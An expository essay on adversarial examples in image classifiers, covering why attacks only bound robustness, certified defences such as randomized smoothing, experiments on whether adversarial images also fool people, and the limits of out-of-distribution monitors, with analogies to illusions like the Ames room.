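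A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better search might find a change to the input that fools it. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and later attacks may lower it.

Many defences made adversarial inputs harder to find without removing the errors they exploit. Most attacks follow the slope of the network's error, changing the input in whichever direction increases the error. If a defence rounds the inputs, the slope becomes flat almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow, but inputs that fool the network still exist. An attacker can find them by estimating the slope from a smoother copy of the network, or by trying many changes and watching the outputs. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used methods of this kind to defeat seven of nine recent defences, six of them completely.

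RobustBench tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, three of which use the network's gradients. In RobustBench's 2020 table, four methods published as defences in 2019 and 2020 had accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35% under attack. Their accuracies on unaltered inputs were between 89% and 94%, so the weakness wasn't apparent until someone used a stronger test.

A fixed test can also miss weaknesses specific to one defence. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues overcame all 13 published defences they examined with attacks designed for each one, although the original papers already included attempts at such attacks. RobustBench accepts only certain kinds of network, to exclude defences that merely hide the slope. This makes its figures more comparable than those in individual papers, but they are still upper limits on robustness.

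### What a guarantee covers

A certified defence proves that no permitted change can alter the detector's answer, instead of searching for a change that does. The proof is simple for the weighted sum. If the score is more than *εmn* above the boundary, no permitted change can bring it below. In the photograph example, a score of 6 would be safe but a score of 5 would not. For a deep network, engineers can calculate the range of values that each layer could produce and check whether the wrong answer is possible. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify an image that is safe.

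Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee in 2019 that works for networks of any size. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and gives the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of the noisy copies, more than half, get this answer. Then no change to the image with a total length below *σ* × *z* can alter the result, where *z* is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. A short change shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one.

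With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 99%, *z* is 2.33 and the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 1.16. Moving all 150,528 inputs of the earlier photograph by one level is a change of length 1.52, so even a nearly unanimous vote doesn't guarantee protection against the change that defeated the weighted sum. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of photographs against changes of length 0.5. They used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, and because they estimated *p* from this sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

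A certificate applies to one image and one set of changes. A sticker on a stop sign alters a few hundred pixels by a large amount, so it isn't covered by a limit of 8/255 per value or by a small limit on the total length of the change. Engineers can certify against patches of a given size, but that is a separate guarantee with its own drawbacks. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is correct. If a certified gun detector mistook a crisp packet for a gun, the certificate would show only that no change within the certified limit could correct the mistake.

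## Whether people and machines are misled by the same images

An adversarial change to an image of a dog can make a network classify it as a frog while people still see a dog. Writers often compare such images to the optical illusions that mislead people. If the comparison is right, in both cases a detector relies on a cue where that cue no longer indicates the target. Experiments can also test the stronger claim that the same altered images mislead both people and networks.

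### A room designed for one viewpoint

Around 1940, the American scientist Adelbert Ames Jr. designed a distorted room that looks ordinary through a peephole. *Distorted Room*, a page from the Exploratorium science museum in San Francisco, describes a full-sized version. The far wall slants away from the viewer, but the proportions of the floor tiles, window frames and ceiling mouldings make it look like one side of a cube.

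A builder could work out the shape of such a room from an ordinary one:

1. Choose a position for the peephole and draw a straight line from it to every point on the far wall.
2. Slide each point along its own line. Its direction from the peephole stays the same, so it still projects to the same spot in the viewer's eye.
3. Leave the right-hand corner in place, slide the left-hand corner to twice its distance, and run the wall straight between them.
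4. Reshape the floor, ceiling and windows in the same way. Everything at the left-hand corner must be twice as tall to fill the same angle.

The people inside the room are their normal size, but someone in the left-hand corner is twice as far from the viewer as someone in the right-hand corner, and so takes up half the visual angle. Because the two corners seem equally far away, the person on the left looks half as tall and seems to grow while walking to the right.

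The peephole makes viewers look with one eye from the only point where the illusion works. If they could move their heads sideways, the left-hand corner would shift across their view about half as far as the right-hand one, whereas the corners of an ordinary room would shift equally. Using both eyes would allow a similar comparison without movement.

Textbooks often use the Ames room, a distorted room that looks rectangular from one viewpoint, to argue that images are ambiguous. The psychologist Sverker Runeson replied in 1988 that gravity and building practice rule out nearly all the distorted rooms that geometry allows, so an image that looks like a rectangular room almost always comes from one. Favela and Chemero, who defend Gibson's theory of perception, treat illusions as perception in conditions unlike those in which our eyes evolved. They argue that such errors appear when an animal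 can't or doesn't explore enough.

The light that reaches the peephole of an Ames room is the same as from an ordinary room, so a camera and a network placed there would have no more information than a person. An adversarial photograph, by contrast, contains enough evidence for the right answer, since people can name the object in it, but the network still gets it wrong.

Illusions on paper are a closer match because the viewer can see everything needed to judge correctly. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines are equally long, but the one with outward-pointing fins looks longer. Gregory (1963) proposed that such figures are flat projections of typical views of solid objects. A line with outward fins resembles the far corner of a room. If the visual system allows for distance by enlarging what seems far away, it will enlarge this line too. The illusion would then come from applying a cue that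 works in rooms to a flat drawing. But the illusion also appears when circles replace the fins, which perspective does not explain.

### Photographs shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image changes designed to fool neural networks also affect people. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, reasoning that a change that fools many networks might also fool a brain. They also gave each network a filter that blurred the outer parts of the image, as human vision does away from the centre of gaze.

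The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), then a series of high-contrast patterns to interrupt further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes shifted each colour value by up to 32 of 256 levels. People could notice these changes, but when they had time to look, they usually still recognised the same object.

Any change might lower accuracy simply by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the amount of change but broke its match with the picture. Two networks that had not been used to design the changes gave different answers on fewer than 1.5% of these control images, whereas the unflipped changes fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

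Each participant was tested on up to three pairs of categories, which gave 91 comparisons. In 61 of them, participants were less accurate with the adversarial changes than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to describe the same experiment and puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

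The flipped control cannot rule out that an unflipped pattern covers the very edges that distinguish a cat from a dog. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also altered pictures of other things, such as an aeroplane, towards either "cat" or "dog", and asked people to choose between those two labels. Covering parts of an aeroplane gives no reason to prefer "dog", yet people chose the favoured label more often than chance would predict. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not slowly.

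Elsayed and colleagues seem to have slightly overstated their conclusion that adversarial images do not fool people who have unlimited time. In a later version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls. They accept that some of this difference may come from changes that hide useful parts of the picture.

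### Guessing what the machine said

An image that looks like nothing to people at first sight can also fool a network. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments and asked most of them to guess the label a machine had given to each image. Several experiments used patterns evolved by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, such as the "baseball" with red stitching.

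When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they chose from 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. The results were similar whether the researchers asked people to guess the machine's answer or to say what the image was.

The 88% figure is a percentage of people, not of answers, so it can be high even when agreement is weak. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated from the same data that people chose the machine's label for about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected from guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on half or more of the images.

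The scoring method explains the gap. Participants who matched the machine on at least two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it on exactly one. If people chose at random, 26% would match it on two or more images and 37% on exactly one, so about 45% would count as agreeing with the machine.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether the choice of labels mattered. The network had labelled one image, an orange curve, a "volcano". They offered people that label along with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. With alternatives of this kind, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time across ten images, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time.

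Choosing alternative labels at random can inflate agreement between people and a network. Suppose a viewer sees only that an image is orange, and picks at random among the labels for things that are often orange. The network's label is one of these, as are one in five of the others. With three random alternatives, she will agree with the network 74% of the time, because the alternatives usually don't fit. If all three fit, her agreement falls to 25%. With 48 labels to choose from, it is about 10%, close to the figure for the real participants, so they could have agreed that often in that test without recognising anything.

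Agreement also varied from image to image. The evolved "chainlink fence" looked like a chainlink fence, but people agreed with the network at or below chance level on 21 of the 48 images. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images that networks classified confidently, and people choosing among these did no better than chance. Even for images that ten networks labelled alike, a random person and a random network agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were plausible, while two networks agreed more than 90% of the time.

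### Two pictures and no time limit

A person shown an altered photograph of an omelette will say that it shows an omelette, even if the alteration has made it look slightly more like a cat. To detect such small effects, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. In one experiment, with 389 participants, they altered each version towards a different category and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same omelette, so the omelette itself gave participants no reason to choose one over the other.

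People tended to choose the version the change favoured. With the smallest changes, two levels out of 256, they did so 52% of the time. A network that had not helped to design the changes did so 85.3% of the time. Across all sizes tested, up to 16 levels, people's choices were about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance. Asking about the other category shifted choices towards the other picture, so people were not just picking the sharper or less distorted one. Two further experiments, with 389 and 396 participants, also found small biases in the predicted direction.

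An effect of two percentage points can be real but tiny. If each choice reflects a fixed preference plus normally distributed noise, a rate of 52% corresponds to a preference of 0.05 standard deviations, and 85.3% to one of 1.05, about 21 times as large. Inattention could explain only a little of the gap, because even if people had clicked at random on half the trials, their rate on the other half would be only 54%.

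Veerabadran and colleagues point instead to differences in experience and structure. People see a moving, three-dimensional world and use their vision for much more than naming things. The visual cortex also has many feedback connections, which common image classifiers lack. Other researchers have found that networks become harder to fool when they learn from more images, do several tasks or have feedback connections. These findings make the explanation plausible but don't show how much each difference contributes.

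### Images made with robust networks

The effect on people is much larger if the changes come from networks that have gone through adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such networks to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal and showed each photograph for 200 milliseconds. The 119 participants then chose among the nine animals.

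At the largest change in the main tests, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers altered a photograph to make people see a particular animal, people reported that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Changes of the same size generated with an ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the chosen animal within the same size limit. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so brief exposure can't be the main reason for the effect.

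| Experiment | Viewing time | Largest change | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 32 levels per value | 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped changes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest changes | No limit | 2 levels per value | Favoured picture chosen 52% of the time, against 50% by guessing |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 milliseconds | Total length of 30 | Chosen animal reported 60% of the time, against 11% by guessing |

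The rows differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most. The comparison within Gaziv and colleagues' experiment is more informative because only the network changed. The cues a network still uses after adversarial training are probably closer to those people use, so an attack on it has to alter something people can see.

Whether these changes are small is debatable. Spread evenly, a change with a total length of 30 would shift each of the photograph's 150,528 values by about 20 levels. Random changes of this length don't stop people recognising an object, and two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. But a change of the same length could instead shift 15% of the values by a fifth of their full range, perhaps enough to shade in a beak, and a careful artist might be able to turn a dog into a bird within the limit.

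#### Fooled, or shown a different picture?

If altering an image has added a faint but recognisable bird, a person who reports a bird may not be mistaken. Gaziv and colleagues also started from pure noise, and people then reported the chosen animal about 70% of the time. The noise contained no animal to begin with, so the method can evidently create a recognisable animal as well as disrupt recognition of one already there.

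Elsayed and colleagues defined the correct answer for an altered image as what people see when they have unlimited time. By that standard, people with unlimited time can never be wrong. Illusions can be checked independently of what people see. A tape measure shows that the Ames room is distorted, and a ruler shows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal. A comparable test of adversarial changes would use real objects, such as a painted model that people take for something else until they pick it up.

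### Tests that treat people and networks differently

An attacker can calculate exactly how a network will respond to each change to an image, but nobody can do this for a brain. Researchers therefore have to design changes on networks and hope the changes carry over to people. Some, such as Nakkiran's network-specific changes, don't carry over even to another network of the same design, so a change that fails to fool people doesn't prove that they see differently from networks. The measured effects on people are also minimums, since better-designed changes might have larger effects.

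Gaziv and colleagues allowed for this by comparing people with a second copy of the robust network, trained separately from the one used to design the image changes. People needed changes about twice as large as this copy did to lose the same amount of accuracy. This gap is much smaller than in the usual comparison, which uses changes designed to mislead the network being tested rather than people.

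The limits of eyesight can also make people and networks respond differently to an image. Zhou and Firestone point out that some adversarial changes are smaller than one brightness level, so a screen can't display them. A network that receives the file directly therefore processes changes that the person never saw. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight can't be the main explanation, because changing an object's colour or pose can also make a network misidentify it, and people see those changes easily.

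Other conditions make people and networks look more alike than they are. Random labels raised people's agreement with the machine, and very short viewing times lower people's accuracy enough for small influences to become detectable. Both conditions are suitable for testing whether people are sensitive to a cue at all, but the results don't show how often an adversarial photograph would mislead someone who looks at it normally and can describe it in their own words.

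### Equal scores and different mistakes

Even under the same conditions, people and networks can have equal accuracy and make different mistakes. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2020, called error consistency. It compares how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images with how often this would happen by chance:

consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

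If two observers are each right on 80% of images and their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their consistency is 0.5, because they reach half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Geirhos and colleagues found that the consistency between standard networks and people was barely above chance, while people were much more consistent with one another.

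In the LAION-C tests of 2025, the best models at least roughly matched the best people, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether models and people failed on the same pictures. The distortions were not chosen to fool a particular model, so the scores are little evidence of how either group handles adversarial inputs.

Using illusions to compare people and machines is even harder when the models answer questions in words. In late 2024, Tomer Ullman showed vision-language models pictures that resembled famous illusions but weren't illusions, such as circles that look different in size because they *are* different. Many of the models treated them as illusions. A model that says the lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are equal may therefore be repeating what people usually write about the figure. Someone who tests only the famous version can't tell whether the model compared the lines. Developers have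 since replaced those models, and newer ones may do better.

Researchers have also used the overlap between people and robust networks to help people classify images correctly. In 2025, Morgan Talbot and colleagues, including Gaziv, altered training pictures to make the right category easier to recognise, and used a network to choose pictures of suitable difficulty. People trained this way were 33% to 72% more accurate, in relative terms, than a control group on new, unaltered pictures. This is better evidence that people and networks use the same cues than a forced choice between two odd labels, because the learning carried over to ordinary images.

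### Looking again and knowing better

The comparison with illusions fits some adversarial inputs better than others. An attack that alters a faint but predictive pattern, of the kind Ilyas and colleagues found, breaks the link between a cue and its target, much as drawing the Müller-Lyer fins on flat paper does. Other attacks exploit an accident in one network instead of a predictive cue. They usually fail on a second network, whereas most people see the Müller-Lyer illusion.

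A visitor to an Ames room can escape the illusion by stepping away from the peephole. This apparent advantage of people over machines depends partly on which viewpoints the designer prepared for. The Ames room works from only one viewpoint, whereas the plastic turtle that a classifier took for a rifle worked from most angles, so moving the camera would often not have helped. Looking longer does not correct the Müller-Lyer illusion either, and the viewer has to measure the lines with a ruler.

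People can also know that an appearance is false while still seeing it. Someone at the peephole who sees a friend double in height doesn't conclude that the friend has grown. Zhou and Firestone think a similar distinction explains why "bagel" and "baseball" seem such strange labels for the evolved patterns. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier has to choose a label from its list and can't report a mere resemblance. On their view, the network's answer may be closer to a forced guess than to an illusion.

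This doesn't justify the network's confidence, which was above 99% for many of these patterns, while people's answers to the same images were spread over many labels. People can also be influenced without being aware of it. The participants who chose the favoured picture 52% of the time probably couldn't have said why. This result is the best evidence that tiny adversarial changes affect people who have time to look, but the effect is far weaker than an ordinary illusion or a network's mistake.

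## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and checking further

A visitor to an Ames room can tell that something is odd about it, but an image classifier doesn't flag unfamiliar inputs unless engineers add a way to do so. They usually add a monitor, a second detector that flags inputs unlike the training data. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. When the monitor flags an input, the system can withhold its answer, take another measurement or refer the input to a person.

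A monitor also relies on a cue, so it can miss unfamiliar inputs that look ordinary by that cue and raise false alarms for familiar inputs that look unusual.

### A threshold on confidence

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the classifier's own confidence as the cue:

1. The classifier gives each label a score.
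2. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, which gives a probability for each label.
3. The monitor takes the largest probability as the classifier's confidence.
4. Engineers choose a threshold that most familiar inputs exceed, often 95% of them, and the monitor flags every input below it.

A classifier can be very confident about nonsense because its confidence is calculated from exponentials of its scores, which grow quickly. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the top class a confidence of 94%, and doubling them raises it to 99.7%. One classifier trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Real digits usually got even higher confidence, so a monitor based on confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUC of 0.90.

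The method did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* text to label parts of speech, the method's AUC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on blogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

Confidence also falls when two labels compete, which happens with familiar images too. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at ImageNet photographs with several correct labels. Confidence-based monitors separated these from unfamiliar photographs with an AUC of only about 0.6.

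### Distance from the training examples

A second method ignores the final scores and looks at the features, the numbers that the network's layers compute from an image. The version in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) combines several layers, but with one layer it works like this:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
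2. Calculate the average features for each label, and how much images vary around these averages.
3. For a new input, find the nearest average, measuring distance in units of that variation.
4. Flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

This measure is called the Mahalanobis distance. A difference of 5 counts as five standard deviations in a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but as only half of one where the standard deviation is 10. (The full formula also allows for correlations between features.)

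Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method's AUC for recognising the dogs as unfamiliar was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

In any detector, a look-alike with exactly the same last-layer features as a target is also the same distance from the training examples. The network calculates its confidence from those features, so it gives both inputs the same confidence, and no threshold on distance or confidence can separate them.

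Even when some features distinguish unfamiliar images, the other features can obscure the difference. Li and colleagues improved the distance method's AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and the combinations that worked best for one collection made the monitor worse on others.

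### Likelihood under a model of the data

A generative model learns how likely each image is, so a monitor could flag the unlikely ones. This seems to avoid the problem with cats and dogs, because the model has to represent the whole image and not just the features that separate the labels.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a likelier image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the model assigned a typical house number a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model also assigned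 higher likelihoods to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

The spread of the data helps to explain this. Suppose the familiar images consist of 3,072 independent numbers, each normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The most likely image is all zeros, yet a training set would never contain anything like it, because the numbers in a real image are scattered. Even a perfect model would assign unfamiliar images with the same averages and half the standard deviation a likelihood about 2¹⁶⁶⁰ times that of familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues also attribute the difference partly to the averages and variances of the two collections.

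Engineers could also flag images that are *too* likely. But Li and colleagues note that the several ways to define a typical image give very different results, and that choosing between them can be arbitrary.

They also give an example in which a more accurate model of the familiar data is worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that describes the familiar values perfectly has an AUC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero has an AUC of 0.92, because it assigns lower probability to higher values, and the unfamiliar values tend to be higher. As in signal detection theory, the best decision depends on how common a value is among unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar ones. A model of the familiar data estimates only how common it is among familiar inputs.

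### Confident far from the data

One might expect confidence at least to fall for inputs that are nothing like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a very common kind of network it does the opposite. In outline:

1. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every label's score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.
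2. Multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, so that it moves outwards in a straight line. After some point it stays in one region for good.
3. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels have identical weights, the rates almost always differ, so one score pulls away from the rest.
4. Softmax turns the growing gap into a confidence that approaches 100%.

With two labels, a gap of 1 between their scores gives a confidence of 73%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. A rule that withholds low-confidence answers therefore can't catch unfamiliar inputs that produce a large gap.

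The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to photographs, where pixel brightness has a maximum, though networks are often overconfident about photographs too. Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to give every label the same probability on noise images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra label to the network and proves that this stops confidence in the original labels from growing arbitrarily high far from the data. Neither remedy is aimed at look-alikes, which the network represents as close to its training data.

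### What no monitor can learn

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when any method could succeed at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest possible error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated set.

Their first result is that detection is generally not learnable when the two kinds of input overlap. For example, whether a gun detector should flag an image of a perfect replica depends on how common replicas are where the detector is used, and its training images contain no information about that.

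The second result is that detection can be unlearnable even when ordinary and new inputs don't overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the algorithm chooses from rules of limited complexity, as it does with an ordinary neural network. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and there is no way to tell from the examples whether an input in a gap is an ordinary case that the sample missed or something new.

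Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, such as a finite number of possible inputs. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are so many possible photographs that this helps little in practice. The researchers conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar limits for the AUC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

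Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They use a weaker definition of learnability, in which the number of examples needed can depend on the data and needn't have a limit fixed in advance. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance from every familiar one. A monitor that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as examples accumulate. They also proved that without such a gap, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even under the weaker definition. The positive result doesn't cover look-alikes unless the monitor measures distance by something other than the cue they share with familiar inputs.

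### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think the monitors measure the wrong thing. The monitors are meant to detect inputs from a different distribution, but a confidence threshold tests whether the classifier has low confidence in its label, and a distance threshold tests whether the features are unusual. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has whatever feature the classifier uses to tell dogs from cats.

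They tested several proposed remedies:

- Training a network to be unsure about a sample of unfamiliar images helped it to detect most other kinds. But it made the network more than 10% less accurate on altered images of familiar things.
- Adding a label for "anything else" helped only with things that resembled the examples of it. A network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then flagged bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice.
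- Larger networks learned more features, but slowly. Even the largest, trained on internet-scale data, left more than 5% of error on a difficult test that no method using its features could remove.

I think they are right about what these methods measure, but low confidence can still be a useful sign of unfamiliarity, even though the two are different. How reliably it indicates unfamiliarity, which Brunswik called a cue's ecological validity, depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up. A monitor's published score therefore applies only to unfamiliar inputs like those in its test.

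It is also unclear whether a monitor should flag every unfamiliar input. A hospital that buys a new scanner would probably prefer a classifier that still works on the scanner's images to one that rejects them all.

### Current results

The table shows recent results for image classifiers. The CIFAR figures come from *AOE* (2026), and the figures for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). The last two rows, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), are for a newer method that uses a vision-language model. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

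| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Method | AUC | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | Confidence | 0.88 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | Confidence | 0.91 | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | Confidence | 0.80 | 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | Confidence | 0.78 | 59% |
| ImageNet | Very different | Confidence | 0.85 | 51% |
| ImageNet | Very different | Distance | 0.74 | 63% |
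| ImageNet | Similar | Vision-language | 0.84 | 61% |
| ImageNet | Textures | Vision-language | 0.97 | 18% |

The newer method detects close-ups of textures very well but misses three in five of the images that resemble its familiar categories. The first row also shows that a method can have a seemingly respectable AUC and still have a high miss rate.

Early successes have not always carried over to harder tests. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that cut the share of unfamiliar images missed from 34.7% to 4.3% on one of the benchmarks of the time. On the ImageNet test with very different images, ODIN misses 44%.

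Outside photography, the results can be much worse. *MOOD* (2026) tested monitors for models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every monitor given no examples of unfamiliar materials to learn from had a median AUC within 0.01 of chance.

### One alarm in sixty

Suppose a monitor flags 5% of familiar inputs and 80% of unfamiliar ones, which is about the performance shown in the last row of the table. If 1,000 of a million inputs are unfamiliar, the monitor flags 800 of them and misses 200. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar inputs, so only 800 of its 50,750 alarms, or about 1.6%, are correct.

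At 30 seconds per alarm, a person would need 423 hours to check them all. Checking them is worthwhile only if finding an unfamiliar input saves more than 63 times the cost of one check. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than 0.08% of familiar inputs while still catching 80% of unfamiliar ones.

The same monitor is much better at showing that a detector has moved somewhere new. In the conditions the detector was built for, the monitor flags about 51 of every 1,000 inputs. If 30% of the inputs in a new place are unfamiliar, it flags about 275, and an engineer who counted alarms would notice the increase within a day, even without knowing which alarms were correct. But if the new place is full of look-alikes that the monitor flags no more often than familiar inputs, the count doesn't rise.

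### One cue or several

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), distinguishes animals that detect something by a single cue from those that track it by several. Relying on one cue takes few resources and works well enough where that cue is dependable. Ants, for instance, recognise their dead by smell. In 1958 Edward O. Wilson and colleagues put oleic acid, a product of decay, on live ants, and their nestmates carried them to the refuse pile although they were still moving. An animal that also used movement as a cue would not have made this mistake.

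Sterelny argues that tracking by several cues is worth the extra resources mainly in hostile surroundings, where predators, prey and rivals gain by making each other's cues unreliable. By that reasoning, one cue is enough for a smoke alarm kept away from the stove, but a detector that people want to defeat needs more.

An animal can also get more information from one sense by using it again. Gibson stressed that perceivers move, and that what they see changes as they do. A driver who suspects that a barn is papier-mâché can get out and walk round it. Critics thought this made Gibson's theory too easy to defend, because his followers could blame any mistake on the animal not looking for long enough. His followers answered that animals in natural surroundings can nearly always look again. The claim that a longer look would have corrected a mistake can be tested if someone specifies in advance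 which view would distinguish the target from the look-alike. With some look-alikes, the animal gets that information only after it has started to respond, as when a shark has to dig up buried electrodes before it can find that there is no fish.

In 2008, Thomas Ings and Lars Chittka measured the benefits and drawbacks of closer inspection. They let bumblebees forage on artificial flowers, some of which held robotic crab spiders that briefly trapped any bee that landed. When the spiders matched the flowers' colour, the bees learned to slow down and inspect each flower for longer. They then avoided camouflaged spiders about as well as conspicuous ones, but they spent more time foraging and rejected more safe flowers than bees that had met only conspicuous spiders.

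### When a second opinion adds nothing

To see how much a second monitor would help the one that was right in 1.6% of its alarms, suppose the second has the same error rates and the system raises an alarm only when both flag an input. If their errors are unrelated, both flag 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of familiar inputs. If their responses have a correlation *r* among familiar inputs, the share is 0.05² + *r* × 0.05 × 0.95. The same reasoning gives the share of unfamiliar inputs that both catch.

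| Correlation between the monitors | False alarms | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,498 | 640 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 26,224 | 720 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 49,950 | 800 | 1.6% |

Requiring a second, independent monitor to agree makes each alarm about 13 times as likely to be correct, but the system misses 160 more unfamiliar inputs. If the monitors have a correlation of 0.5, most of the gain disappears. If the system instead raised an alarm when either monitor flagged an input, two independent monitors would catch 960 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs but give 97,403 false alarms.

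Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that monitors built on the same network often share errors. Adding the confidence score to the distance score improved detection of textures for some networks. On two other collections of unfamiliar images, the combination had no clear advantage over either score alone. We should expect this result if both scores depend on features that the unfamiliar images share with familiar ones.

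Repeated views of an object help less when they share the same error. Suppose a gun detector flags a crisp packet in 10% of video frames, and the system waits for three flagged frames in a row before reporting a gun. If errors are independent between frames, all three frames in a set will be flagged only 0.1% of the time. But if one packet in ten is held so that it looks like a gun in every frame, and the others never do, the figure is still 10%. Waiting for the person to turn around would then help more than collecting further frames of the same pose.

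Hein and colleagues suggest that when an input is unfamiliar, a car should turn to redundant sensors and a medical system to a doctor. A second sensor helps most when it measures something different from the first. Ground radars could therefore check the Soviet satellites' warning in 1983, whereas a second satellite with the same kind of sensor and a similar view of the clouds might have given the same false warning.

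### Abstaining and asking a person

A classifier that abstains gives no answer when its confidence is low. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv used this to guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 2% on ImageNet, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. The network had to leave about 40% of the images unanswered. The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as those used to set the confidence threshold, so it no longer holds when the detector is used outside those conditions.

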